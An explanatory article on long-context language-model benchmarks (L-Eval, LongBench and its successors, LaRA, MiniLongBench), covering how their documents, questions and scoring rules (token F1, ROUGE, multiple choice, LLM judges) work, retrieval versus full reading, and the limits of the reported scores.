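# Benchmarks for long-context language models: what LongBench, L-Eval and LaRA measure, and how out-of-distribution generalisation is tested

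## What is a long-context benchmark?

A long-context benchmark is a standard set of questions about long texts, used to test language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Each text might be a novel, an annual report, a collection of research papers or the transcript of a meeting. The model has to find a fact in the text, compare two parts of it, draw an inference or write a summary, and a fixed rule turns its answers into a score. Because every model gets the same questions and is scored by the same rule, researchers can compare models. They can also compare methods, for instance by testing whether a model does better with the whole document or with a few extracts. L-Eval and LongBench, both from 2023, and LaRA, from 2025, are benchmarks of this kind.

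### Tokens and context windows

A language model takes in text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or punctuation marks. An English token is on average somewhat shorter than a word; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 characters for its Claude models. The ratio of tokens to words depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, and can change between generations of the same product. A million tokens came to about 750,000 words on older Claude models and come to about 555,000 on newer ones, according to *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's overview of a model released in September 2026. Lengths in benchmark papers therefore need some care, as some papers count words and others count tokens. At those two ratios, a document of 128,000 tokens, a common size in these tests, could hold from about 71,000 to 96,000 words.

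The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that this limit covers the instructions, the document, the question and the answer the model is writing. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Windows were far smaller when the first long-context benchmarks appeared, and 128,000 tokens was still a typical limit in 2024.

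Long-context benchmarks measure how well a model uses the text in its context window. The window's size only determines how much text fits, and according to Anthropic's documentation, accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows.

### Full reading and retrieval

A model can answer a question about a long document in two common ways. In long-context reading (LC), the model receives the whole document together with the question. The document has to fit in the context window, and the user pays for every token of it.

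In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model that writes the answer receives only the passages that a search selects. A program first splits the document into chunks of a few hundred words, often with some overlap so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one chunk. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. It converts the question the same way, and the search returns the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each of these chunks and reorders them by relevance. The answering model then receives the top few chunks.

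*LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 600-token chunks with an overlap of 100 tokens and passed five of them to the answer model, at most 3,000 tokens from a document that might run to 128,000. Its search combined embeddings with BM25, an older formula that ranks a chunk by the words it shares with the question.

Retrieval saves a lot of computation, but there is a large risk that the search misses something. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), a comparison by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, found that full reading scored higher on average with all three models tested. Retrieval often failed on questions that need several steps. For example, to find the nationality of a song's performer, one must identify the performer before searching for their nationality. However, the two methods gave identical answers, some right and some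 wrong, on 63 per cent of the questions, so the extra computation for full reading made no difference there. Routers, which choose a method for each question, are motivated by this overlap.

### The parts of a benchmark

A long-context benchmark has five parts: the documents, the questions, a reference answer for each question, a prompt template and a scoring rule. The template is the fixed text into which the tester inserts the document and the question, and it usually specifies the form of the answer. The Google DeepMind and Michigan researchers noticed that models sometimes reproduced a reference answer word for word when its wording wasn't in the passage, presumably because the models had seen the dataset in training. They therefore added an instruction to the template to answer "based only on the provided passage".

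The tester must also decide how to handle documents that exceed the window, and this choice can change scores considerably. ∞Bench, a 2024 benchmark whose documents average well over 100,000 tokens, drops the middle of any document that is too long, which may remove the answer. For its multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues instead split each overlong document into parts that fit, put the question to the model once per part, and took a vote among the answers. This raised the score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, from 67.7 to 87.9, above the 76.0 that the far stronger GPT-4o scored under the usual procedure. A benchmark score thus depends on the template and the way of handling length as well as the model, so two papers' results for the same model on the same benchmark may come from different tests.

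### Scoring rules

The strictest rule is exact match, which gives an answer 1 if it is the same string as the reference and 0 otherwise. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a collection of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, used it alongside token F1, a more forgiving measure. Both measures ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and if a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. *BOS Summary* (2026) still reports both for QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in dialogue.

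Even careful people's answers can fail exact match. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one human answer to each question against the others, it matched exactly 77.0 per cent of the time, while the average F1 was 86.8 per cent. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

Token F1 treats the answer and the reference as two bags of words, without regard to order, and counts the words they share. (The "tokens" here are in practice ordinary words.) Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer:

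$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the answer shares no words with the reference answer, F1 is 0. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so listing every name in the book does not produce a high score.

Li and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong. The reference answer is "Allyson Kalia", and the model replies: "Allyson Kalia is convicted of the murder of Kiran's younger brother, Rosetta." The reply is correct. It has twelve words, two of which are in the reference, so precision is 2/12. Both words of the reference appear in the reply, so recall is 1. Then

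$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{12} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{12} + 1} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

Dropping "the", as the SQuAD rule requires, leaves eleven words and an F1 of 0.31. Exact match gives the reply 0. The wrong answer "Allyson Smith" would score higher, with a precision and recall of one half each and an F1 of 0.5. This scoring works tolerably for bare names and dates but badly for answers in full sentences, which chat models normally give.

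Summaries have no single right wording, and the usual automatic measure for them has been ROUGE. The paper that introduced it, *ROUGE* (2004), defines several variants, which count the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words), longer word sequences or word pairs that a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. But two summaries of the same court case share a good deal of vocabulary even when one is inaccurate. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, compared summaries of legal documents from GPT-4o and from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. At the full input length, GPT-4o scored 23.8 on ROUGE and Llama-3.2-1B scored 22.0, but under a grading procedure built on a language model they scored 53.5 and 15.1.

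Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the model picks one of the listed options, which is either right or wrong. This makes grading easy, but the measurement is coarser. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, so a score of 25 per cent is effectively zero. Partial understanding of a document also earns the same mark as full understanding if both lead to the same option.

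The remaining method is an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, usually against a reference in these benchmarks. For LaRA, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the reference and the model's answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Yen and colleagues wanted finer grades for one of their question sets, so their judge awarded 0 to 3 points for correctness and multiplied them by 0 or 1 for fluency. The choice of scoring method can change how hard a test appears. When Li and colleagues used a language model to re-mark answers to the open questions in ∞Bench, GPT-4o's score rose from 31.5 to 82.9, so most of its apparent failure had come from how it phrased its answers.

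LLM judges also make errors. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, described three biases: judges tended to prefer an answer because of its position, because it was longer, or because they had written it themselves. Position bias affects judges that compare two answers, but not those that grade one answer at a time. Length bias is harder to remove, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that its strength varies between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's models may fail on another's. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites over 80 per cent agreement with human preferences for strong judges on general chat, but also a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable grades that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. A judge's consistency is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy.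 Li and colleagues checked LaRA's judge against human graders using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and found high agreement. LaRA's questions are also easy to judge because each has a definite answer.

### Training, validation and test data

A system needs to be tested on examples it was not built on, so developers usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the system on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of it, and keep the test set for a final measurement. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly assigned 80 per cent of SQuAD's 536 articles to training, 10 per cent to validation and 10 per cent to testing. They split the data by article so that no article supplied questions to more than one set. Their simple statistical model reached an F1 of 91.7 per cent on the training articles but 51.0 per cent on the validation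 articles, because much of what it had learned was specific to the training text.

The same applies when nobody trains a model. A researcher who rewords a prompt until its results on fifty questions improve has fitted the prompt to those questions. Development data means all the examples someone uses to make such choices, whether they are choosing model weights, a numerical threshold or the wording of an instruction.

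An in-domain test uses unseen examples from the same source as the development data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that differ systematically from that data, for instance in their documents, tasks, lengths or scoring. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests for a router that chooses between RAG and LC. The in-domain test used 20 per cent of LaRA's questions, with 70 per cent used for training and 10 per cent for validation. The OOD test used LongBench v2, a later benchmark in the LongBench family. Its documents differ from LaRA's, and so do its question format and scoring, because it uses four-option multiple choice instead of open questions with graded answers.

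### Synthetic and natural documents

The documents can be synthetic or natural. In a synthetic test, a program hides a made-up fact (the "needle") in unrelated text (the "haystack"), and the model has to report it. The tester can make the haystack any length, place the needle at any depth and mark the answers automatically. A test on natural documents asks questions about novels, reports or papers that people wrote for other purposes. These questions take more work to write, and the document may already be in the model's training data.

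Developers like needle tests because they are easy to run, but a good score is weak evidence that a model will do well on other tasks. Yen and colleagues evaluated 59 long-context models and found that most got perfect needle scores but differed widely on tasks that required reasoning over the whole input. Scores on the synthetic tests did not reliably predict scores on the practical ones. One likely reason is that the needle stands out. The model usually only has to match a phrase verbatim, whereas a question about a real report may paraphrase the relevant passage or depend on two passages a hundred pages apart.

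Early tests built on natural documents used much shorter texts than today's. ZeroSCROLLS, a 2023 forerunner of later suites, included existing datasets of research papers, government reports and stories. By Yen and colleagues' count, typical lengths in these datasets were 6,000 to 12,000 tokens.

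## How are L-Eval and the first LongBench built, and what do they measure?

When L-Eval and LongBench appeared, many language models could take in only a few thousand tokens. Both benchmarks combine existing datasets of long texts with some new ones, all converted to one format. L-Eval focuses on checking questions by hand and finding out which scoring methods work. LongBench has more than twice as many questions, in English and Chinese, and scores them all automatically with fixed formulas.

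### L-Eval's documents and questions

*L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) contains 508 long documents and more than 2,000 questions and instructions about them, in 20 tasks. The documents include lectures, novels, contracts, patents, earnings calls, hotel reviews, television scripts, meeting transcripts, research papers and Python code. Their average length varies by task, from about 4,000 tokens for lectures from an English-language test to about 62,000 for the novels in NarrativeQA. The longest document has 210,541 tokens.

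Seven of the tasks are closed-ended, meaning each question has a definite answer that a program can check. They cover multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, school mathematics, finding a topic in a long conversation and working out what a piece of code prints. The other 13 tasks are open-ended and call for a free-form answer, a summary or, in one case, a review of a research paper. Each group has about half of the questions.

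L-Eval's team wrote four tasks from scratch, three of which have unusual designs. In Coursera, a multiple-choice task on lecture subtitles, several options can be correct, and a model that misses any of them gets only a quarter of the mark. CodeU uses source code from the Python library NumPy, with the functions renamed Op1, Op2 and so on, so that a model has to read the code rather than remember what each function does. SFiction asks true-or-false questions about science fiction stories whose worlds differ from ours, and poses each question twice, once about the story and once about reality. For example, "We cannot get to the centre of the Earth" is false in one story but true in reality, and a model needs both answers for full marks. The team added the question about reality because weak models that got facts wrong anyway were scoring well on the question about the story.

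Other tasks are harder versions of existing ones. Most models could name the first topic of a long conversation, so An and colleagues asked for the second and third instead, and nearly all the open models then struggled. They also expanded QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories, with a few questions that can't be answered from any single passage, such as how many words the story has.

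The L-Eval team also found many errors in the older datasets. Some NarrativeQA questions were about a main character who never appears in the text, and Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, had identical questions with contradictory answers. To find such errors, the team gave documents and questions to Claude-100k, an early Claude model with a 100,000-token window, and asked for an answer and an explanation. They corrected or removed an item if Claude's answer differed greatly from the reference or if Claude found no answer in the document. This probably improved the data a good deal. It may also have favoured Claude slightly, because the items Claude disputed got the closest scrutiny and the team later tested Claude on the benchmark.

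### Answer length and agreement with human graders

L-Eval's main methodological finding is that token F1 penalises correct answers that are longer than the reference, as chat models' answers usually are. One task uses Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Claude-100k's answers there were on average 135 words longer than the references, and its F1 was 9.84 out of 100. When the prompt gave the reference's word count, Claude's answers came within a word of that length on average, and its F1 rose to 57.76. Under a GPT-4 judge, however, Claude's win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, an OpenAI model with a 16,000-token window, fell from 56 to 51 per cent, so most of the original F1 deficit was due to length.

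An and colleagues recommend stating the expected length in every open-ended prompt, for example "We need a 50-word summary", where 50 is the length of the reference. They call this length-instruction-enhanced evaluation. To see whether it helps, they had seven models answer 85 open-ended questions with and without the length instruction. Three doctoral students graded each answer from 1 to 5. The team then compared the students' ranking of the models with the ranking under each automatic metric, using Kendall's tau:

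$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models ranked alike} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree on half the pairs. The values below come from the average scores that An and colleagues published for the seven models, which make 21 pairs. ROUGE-L is the variant of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

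| Metric | Tau without length instruction | Tau with length instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.95 | 1.00 |

An and colleagues give ROUGE-L's starting value as 0.5, but that figure fits the published token F1 scores better. Without length instructions, Claude came third on both word-matching metrics, behind two versions of GPT-3.5, while the human graders ranked it first.

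With only 21 pairs, reversing one pair changes tau by about 0.1. The models also ranged from poor to good, which makes them easier to rank, so GPT-4's perfect score doesn't show that it could separate two models of similar quality.

Giving the model a target length also has drawbacks. It puts a fact about the answer in the prompt that an ordinary user wouldn't know, and it can lower the scores of models that handle length instructions badly. ChatGLM2-32k, a small open model, did slightly worse on hotel-review summaries with a target length, under both ROUGE-L and the GPT-4 judge. But the human grades rose for all seven models, Claude's from 3.08 to 4.04, so the graders evidently preferred the shorter answers too.

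### An L-Eval item from input to score

One Natural Questions item asks when the second season of *The Handmaid's Tale* started. The model receives long Wikipedia text, the question and an instruction to answer in three words, the length of the reference answer, "April 25, 2018". If the text is too long for the model's context window, the tester cuts off the end.

A reply that gives only the three-word date gets an F1 of 1. If the model instead writes 138 words that include the date, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 3/138 and F1 to 0.04. That reply is 135 words too long, which is about how far Claude's replies run over on average.

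GPT-4 can also judge the same reply. It receives the question, the reference and two replies, one of them from GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, and picks the better one or declares a tie. It doesn't see the source text, because L-Eval's documents were often too long for the GPT-4 of 2023. It therefore can't verify details that are missing from the reference, and the judging prompt includes an instruction not to count them in a reply's favour. GPT-4 judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to offset position bias. A win counts as one point and a tie as half a point. Using GPT-4 on all of the open-ended questions was too expensive, so An and colleagues used it on 96 of them, which cost about $5.

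### LongBench's tasks and prompts

*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) combines 4,750 items from 21 datasets in six categories. The English texts average 6,711 words and the Chinese texts 13,386 characters. Five of the source datasets also appear in L-Eval.

| Category | Datasets | Items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | NarrativeQA, Qasper, MultiFieldQA (English and Chinese) | 750 | Token F1 |
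| Questions on several documents | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, DuReader | 800 | Token F1; ROUGE-L for DuReader |
| Summarisation | GovReport, QMSum, MultiNews, VCSUM | 800 | ROUGE-L |
| Few-shot learning | TREC, LSHT, TriviaQA, SAMSum | 800 | Accuracy for TREC and LSHT; F1 for TriviaQA; ROUGE-L for SAMSum |
| Synthetic tasks | PassageCount, PassageRetrieval (English and Chinese) | 600 | Exact match |
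| Code completion | LCC, RepoBench-P | 1,000 | Edit similarity |

In the few-shot tasks, the long text is a list of solved examples, and the model has to handle a new case the same way. A TREC item contains between 100 and 600 questions labelled by type, followed by one for the model to label. In code completion, the model writes the next line of a program. Its answer is scored by edit similarity, which depends on how many single-character changes would turn the model's line into the real one.

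The source datasets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue were originally too short for a long-context test, because they supplied each question with only a few relevant paragraphs and some irrelevant ones. Bai and colleagues replaced these paragraphs with the full Wikipedia passages that contained them, added as many irrelevant passages as a length limit allowed, and shuffled the passages. For the new MultiFieldQA dataset, three doctoral students wrote questions on legal documents, government reports, encyclopedia articles and research papers, and placed the evidence at varied points in the text. Average length still varies greatly across the datasets, from 18,409 words in NarrativeQA to 2,113 in MultiNews and 1,235 in LCC. Even the models of 2023 could generally process texts as short as those in the last two without truncation.

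Each LongBench dataset has one fixed prompt template, and most templates place the instruction both before and after the long text. Bai and colleagues also use these templates to control answer length. For HotpotQA, they instruct the model to give only the answer, and they cut off the output after 32 tokens. This avoids revealing the length of the reference answer, but a model that ignores the instruction still gets a low F1. They acknowledge that LongBench scores partly reflect how well a model follows instructions.

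When an input exceeds a model's window of *M* tokens, LongBench keeps the first *M*/2 and the last *M*/2 tokens and deletes the middle, because the instruction and the question are usually at the beginning or end. L-Eval instead cuts the end of the document, so a model with a small window can miss different answers in the two suites even when the document is the same.

### A LongBench item from input to score

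The English PassageRetrieval task shows how much the cut can matter. To make an item, a program draws 30 passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-3.5-Turbo writes a summary of one of them, say the seventeenth. The prompt contains the numbered passages, then the summary, then a request to identify the summarised passage in the form "Paragraph 1". In this example, the reply "Paragraph 17" scores 1 and any other number scores 0.

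These items average 9,289 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. A model with a 4,000-token window receives about a third of that, perhaps five passages from each end, which leaves out the seventeenth. Llama2-7B-chat, an open model with a window of that size, got 9.8 per cent of the items right, compared with 71.0 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k.

A dataset's score is the average over its items. Bai and colleagues average the dataset scores within each category, then average the six category scores to get the overall score. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 45.1, 36.2, 23.9, 57.6, 51.0 and 54.1 in the six categories, in the order of the table, for an overall score of 44.7.

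The categories count equally in this average, but some separate models far more than others. All eight models tested scored between 15.2 and 24.8 on summarisation, probably because ROUGE-L responds weakly to quality. On the synthetic tasks, ChatGLM2-6B-32k scored 47.7 and Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k, another small open model, scored 5.3. Their overall scores were 41.4 and 30.5, and the synthetic tasks account for about two thirds of that gap. Bai and colleagues warn that such tasks can dominate a ranking and advise reading each category separately. PassageCount, in which the model counts the distinct passages in a shuffled and partly duplicated set, contributes almost nothing, because no model scored above 6.5.

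### LongBench-E and the effect of length

LongBench's overall score doesn't show whether a model gets worse as texts get longer. Comparing scores on its long and short items wouldn't show this either, because they mostly come from different tasks, so a low score on the longest texts might only mean that questions about novels are hard.

LongBench-E addresses this by balancing text lengths within each task. Bai and colleagues took 13 of the English datasets and drew, where they could, 100 items from each of three bands: under 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, and over 8,000. The average score of GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k fell from 51.5 in the shortest band to 47.4 in the middle band and 42.4 in the longest. ChatGLM2-6B-32k scored 44.2 in the shortest band and 43.1 in the longest, so the two models performed about equally on the longest texts, although GPT-3.5 was clearly better on short ones.

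The averages combine datasets with opposite trends. As the texts grew longer, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 66.7 per cent on PassageRetrieval but rose from 57.7 to 75.3 per cent on TREC, presumably because longer TREC texts contain more solved examples to learn from. Some length bands are also very small. MultiFieldQA has only 13 items over 8,000 words, and GPT-3.5's score on that dataset fell from 57.4 to 43.0, then rose to 61.8, which is more likely to be noise than a real effect of length. The longest texts also exceeded some models' context windows, so the decline for those models includes the effect of losing the deleted text as well as any difficulty in using the rest.

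### The results in 2023

The commercial models led on both suites. On L-Eval's closed-ended tasks, GPT-4-32k averaged 73.1, Claude-100k 66.0 and GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k 60.7, while the best open model reached 43.5. Claude came first on the open-ended tasks, which generally have longer documents. An and colleagues attribute this lead to its larger context window. On LongBench, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k led with 44.7. ChatGLM2-6B-32k, from the same research group as the benchmark, was second with 41.4, and the other six models scored between 22.6 and 31.6.

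Both teams also compared full reading with retrieval, and their results anticipate later work on routers. An and colleagues gave a 4,000-token version of GPT-3.5 the four most relevant chunks of each document. It averaged 49.7 on the closed-ended tasks, 11 points below the 16,000-token version with full reading. Almost all of that gap came from school mathematics, where retrieval scored 23 and full reading 84. The "document" in that task is a set of 16 worked examples, so searching it for relevant passages makes little sense. On the other five tasks, retrieval averaged 55.1 and full reading 56.1.

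Bai and colleagues tested retrieval on their eight question-answering datasets. With the best search method, Llama2-7B-chat's overall score rose from 19.9 to 24.0, because retrieval could supply passages that its small context window would otherwise have excluded. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's overall score fell from 40.7 to 39.9, but the effect varied by dataset. Retrieval raised its score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 37.7 to 44.9 and lowered it on Qasper from 43.3 to 38.1.

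These scores are now of historical interest. The average English text in LongBench is about 9,000 tokens long, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-6 Astra accepts as input, and even L-Eval's longest document would fit. The truncation rules, which determined the results on many items in 2023, hardly ever apply to such a model.

### Later history and MiniLongBench

The conference version of *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2024) won an Outstanding Paper Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics. Development seems to have stopped soon afterwards. In spring 2025, an index of open-source projects listed no changes to the code repository, OpenLMLab's *LEval*, after July 2024. LongBench v2 came out in 2024, but researchers continued to use the first version, partly for quick comparisons between models.

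Some popular models took 15 to 30 hours to run the full LongBench on eight graphics cards, according to Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) in *MiniLongBench*. They looked for a small subset that would rank models in nearly the same order, and chose 237 items, about 5 per cent of the original. The subset needs 4.5 per cent as much computation and keeps all 21 datasets, with between 4 and 26 items from each.

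Random sampling would be the obvious way to shrink a benchmark. Huang and colleagues found that some random subsets reproduced LongBench's ranking well, but that the results varied too much from one draw to the next. Their own method has three steps. First, they compute an embedding of each item's text, and a standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, condenses it to ten numbers. Second, they take the records of 20 language models on all of LongBench, convert each score to a pass or a fail, and fit a logistic model to the results:

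$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(e_j \cdot \theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Here θ*ᵢ* is a list of ten numbers that describes the model's abilities, *eⱼ* is a matching list that describes which abilities the item requires, and β*ⱼ* is the item's difficulty. The fitting starts with the ten numbers from the first step as *eⱼ* and adjusts them. After this step, two items have similar numbers if the same models tend to pass them. Third, a clustering algorithm sorts the items into 237 groups by these numbers, and the item at the centre of each group goes into the subset.

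A tester can score a new model on the short test by averaging its scores on the 237 items, or by using those scores to estimate the model's θ and then applying the formula to predict its pass rate on all of LongBench. Huang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with the full benchmark's for more than 60 models, including many that were not used to choose the items. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.95 for the direct scores and 0.97 for the predictions.

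Those figures are high, but the models ranged from ones with 135 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger and stronger. Almost any reasonable test would rank most of them correctly. The correlation is weaker evidence that MiniLongBench can distinguish between two good models. For example, it has only six NarrativeQA items, so one answer can shift that dataset's score by up to 17 points.

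The two ways of scoring can also disagree sharply within a category. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.01 out of 1 on code completion when scored directly, the lowest of the 19 models in the detailed results. The prediction method gave it 0.66, ahead of six of the other models. Because the prediction draws on a model's results in every category, it can miss a failure confined to one. Huang and colleagues say that only the rankings matter and that the scores need not match LongBench's. MiniLongBench therefore suits a quick first comparison of many models, but the full set is still needed to separate two closely matched models or to assess one kind of task.

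## Why was LongBench rebuilt, and how do current models score?

By the end of 2024 many models could take in 128,000 tokens, and the average English text in the first LongBench filled only about 7 per cent of that. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) also objected in *LongBench v2* that existing benchmarks often tested facts stated outright in the text, which a search can find, and often used F1 or ROUGE for scoring. Their replacement has much longer documents, harder questions and a single question format. In January 2026 a different team published LongBench Pro, which returns to varied formats and partial credit.

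### LongBench v2's documents and questions

LongBench v2 has 503 questions, about a ninth as many as the first version. All are in English and have four answer options. The documents run from about 8,000 words to 2 million, with a median of 54,000 and an average of 104,000. The last column below shows how often human reviewers chose the right option.

| Category | Questions | Median length (words) | Reviewers' accuracy |
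|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 175 | 51,000 | 55% |
| Questions on several documents | 125 | 34,000 | 36% |
| Learning from a long text | 81 | 71,000 | 63% |
| Long dialogue histories | 39 | 25,000 | 79% |
| Code repositories | 50 | 167,000 | 44% |
| Tables and knowledge graphs | 33 | 49,000 | 73% |

Many of the tasks require some inference. In one, the model has to name the murderer after reading most of a detective novel, in a text that never states the solution outright. In another, it uses a vocabulary book to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. A third is few-shot labelling, as in the first LongBench, but Bai and colleagues renamed the labels so that a model can learn what they mean only from the examples.

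### How people wrote and checked the questions

Bai and colleagues hired 97 annotators, nearly all from universities, and chose 24 of them to review as well. Annotators first uploaded documents they had read or used themselves, such as a textbook or a set of financial reports. The platform converted each document to plain text and rejected any that were under 8,192 words or too similar to an earlier submission.

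The annotator then wrote a question, four options, the correct answer and the evidence for it. The guidelines ruled out questions that needed specialist knowledge, the pictures or a lot of counting, and questions that a single passage could answer. They also banned questions made awkward just so the reviewer would get them wrong.

Next, three fast models (GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash) tried the question. If all three got it right, the platform sent it back as too easy. Otherwise it went to a reviewer, who downloaded the files, started a timer and tried to answer, using search tools within the files if needed. If the reviewer answered correctly in under three minutes, the question also went back. After 15 minutes the reviewer could choose "I don't know the answer". The reviewer then saw the annotator's answer and evidence, and judged whether the answer was objectively correct.

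Annotators could revise a rejected question up to five times. They earned 100 yuan only once a question passed, with bonuses of up to 50 yuan for length and 50 for difficulty. Human reviewers rejected 4 per cent of submissions as unsuitable, 7 per cent as too easy and 4 per cent for a wrong answer.

As a final check, members of the team examined 70 questions. They found 68 fully correct, and they couldn't find the answers to 67 on Google within 15 minutes. They estimate an error rate of about 3 per cent, so even a perfect reader would probably score around 97 per cent. Collecting the data took over two months and cost about 100,000 yuan, which is why the benchmark isn't larger.

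### The human baseline and the difficulty and length bands

The human baseline of 53.7 per cent comes from the answers of the reviewers, who gave up on 8 per cent of the questions. The average document would take about seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the baseline measures how well an educated person can search and skim. The review process also lowered the baseline by removing questions that reviewers answered correctly within three minutes. A model that scores above 53.7 per cent may therefore still do worse than a careful human reader.

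The reviewers probably got some questions wrong because they settled on a plausible wrong option, not because they ran out of time. On questions about several academic papers or textbooks, they got 22 per cent right, slightly below chance, with a median time of about six minutes.

The difficulty bands depend on the same reviews. According to the official leaderboard, *LongBench v2*, the 192 "Easy" questions are those the reviewer answered correctly within ten minutes, so human accuracy on them is 100 per cent by construction. Human accuracy on the 311 "Hard" questions is 25.1 per cent, about the same as guessing.

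The questions also fall into three length bands: Short (under 32,000 words, 180 questions), Medium (32,000 to 128,000, 215 questions) and Long (over 128,000, 108 questions). OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 62.6, 53.5 and 58.1 in these bands, respectively. As in the first LongBench, the mix of tasks varies with length, so Bai and colleagues advise comparing models within a band. Nearly all the models they tested had 128,000-token windows, too small for any document in the Long band, so the researchers cut out the middle of those documents.

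### The retrieval experiment

Bai and colleagues tested whether search alone could solve the questions. They split each document into 512-token chunks, ranked the chunks by similarity to the question and its four options, and gave the model the top 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 in their original order. Sixty-four chunks make about 32,000 tokens, and 256 make about 128,000.

Two of the three models did better with 32,000 retrieved tokens than with the full 128,000-token window and no retrieval. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gained 4.1 points, or about 21 questions, and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus gained less. Neither improved significantly with more than 32,000 retrieved tokens. GPT-4o's best score with retrieval, at 128,000 tokens, was 0.6 points lower than its score with full reading.

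Bai and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5 and GLM-4-Plus make poor use of text beyond 32,000 tokens. That is plausible, but the set-up also favoured retrieval. When a document exceeded the context window, full reading left out the middle, while retrieval could draw on every part. Qwen2.5 also ran without YaRN, which extends a model's context window. In a separate test, YaRN raised the full-reading score of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 39.4 to 42.1, so better settings might have removed much of retrieval's lead.

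They also conclude that retrieval alone can't solve the benchmark. No retrieval setting scored highly, but neither did full reading, and the two were close for GPT-4o. That comparison needs care because a document of median length has roughly 70,000 to 100,000 tokens, so with 256 chunks GPT-4o was reading about half of the documents in full. The average scores could also be close even if there were many questions on which one method succeeded and the other failed. Those are the questions that matter to a router, which chooses between the two methods, and Chen, Li and colleagues later tested theirs on LongBench v2.

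### What multiple choice gains and loses

With four options, a program can mark every answer cheaply and repeatably, and a long reply scores the same as a short one.

However, the program still has to find the chosen option in the reply. When answering directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no valid choice on 13.9 per cent of the questions, and those replies counted as wrong. Bai and colleagues also calculated scores that give each such reply 25 per cent credit, the average expected from guessing. This raises Claude's score from 41.0 to 44.4, almost level with GLM-4-Plus, so the original gap of more than three points between them came mostly from formatting.

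A low score is weak evidence that a model can use the documents. The correct answer is C on about 30 per cent of the questions, so always choosing C would match Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 30.0. GPT-4o got 33.1 per cent right without seeing the documents. A model also gets credit for a correct letter even if it didn't find the evidence that the annotators recorded for that answer. The options give the model clues about what to look for that an ordinary user's question would not.

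The small number of questions adds uncertainty to the scores. For a model that scores 60 per cent on 503 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 4 points. On the 108 Long questions alone, it is about 9 points.

### LongBench Pro

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *LongBench Pro* to combine long, natural documents with finer scoring at a lower cost. It has 1,500 samples, half in English and half in Chinese, covering 25 tasks. The documents come from the public internet, and each is within 20 per cent of one of six lengths: 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Every task has five samples in each language at each length, so the mix of tasks stays the same and comparisons across lengths are fairer than in LongBench v2.

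Only four of the 25 tasks are multiple choice, and most of the others allow partial credit. In one, the model puts the parts of a shuffled story back in order, and its score is the share of pairs it orders correctly. Nine parts make 36 pairs, so a model that swaps two neighbouring parts scores 35/36, or 0.97. On a LongBench v2 question about the order of events, a model that made a similar mistake would choose the wrong option and score 0.

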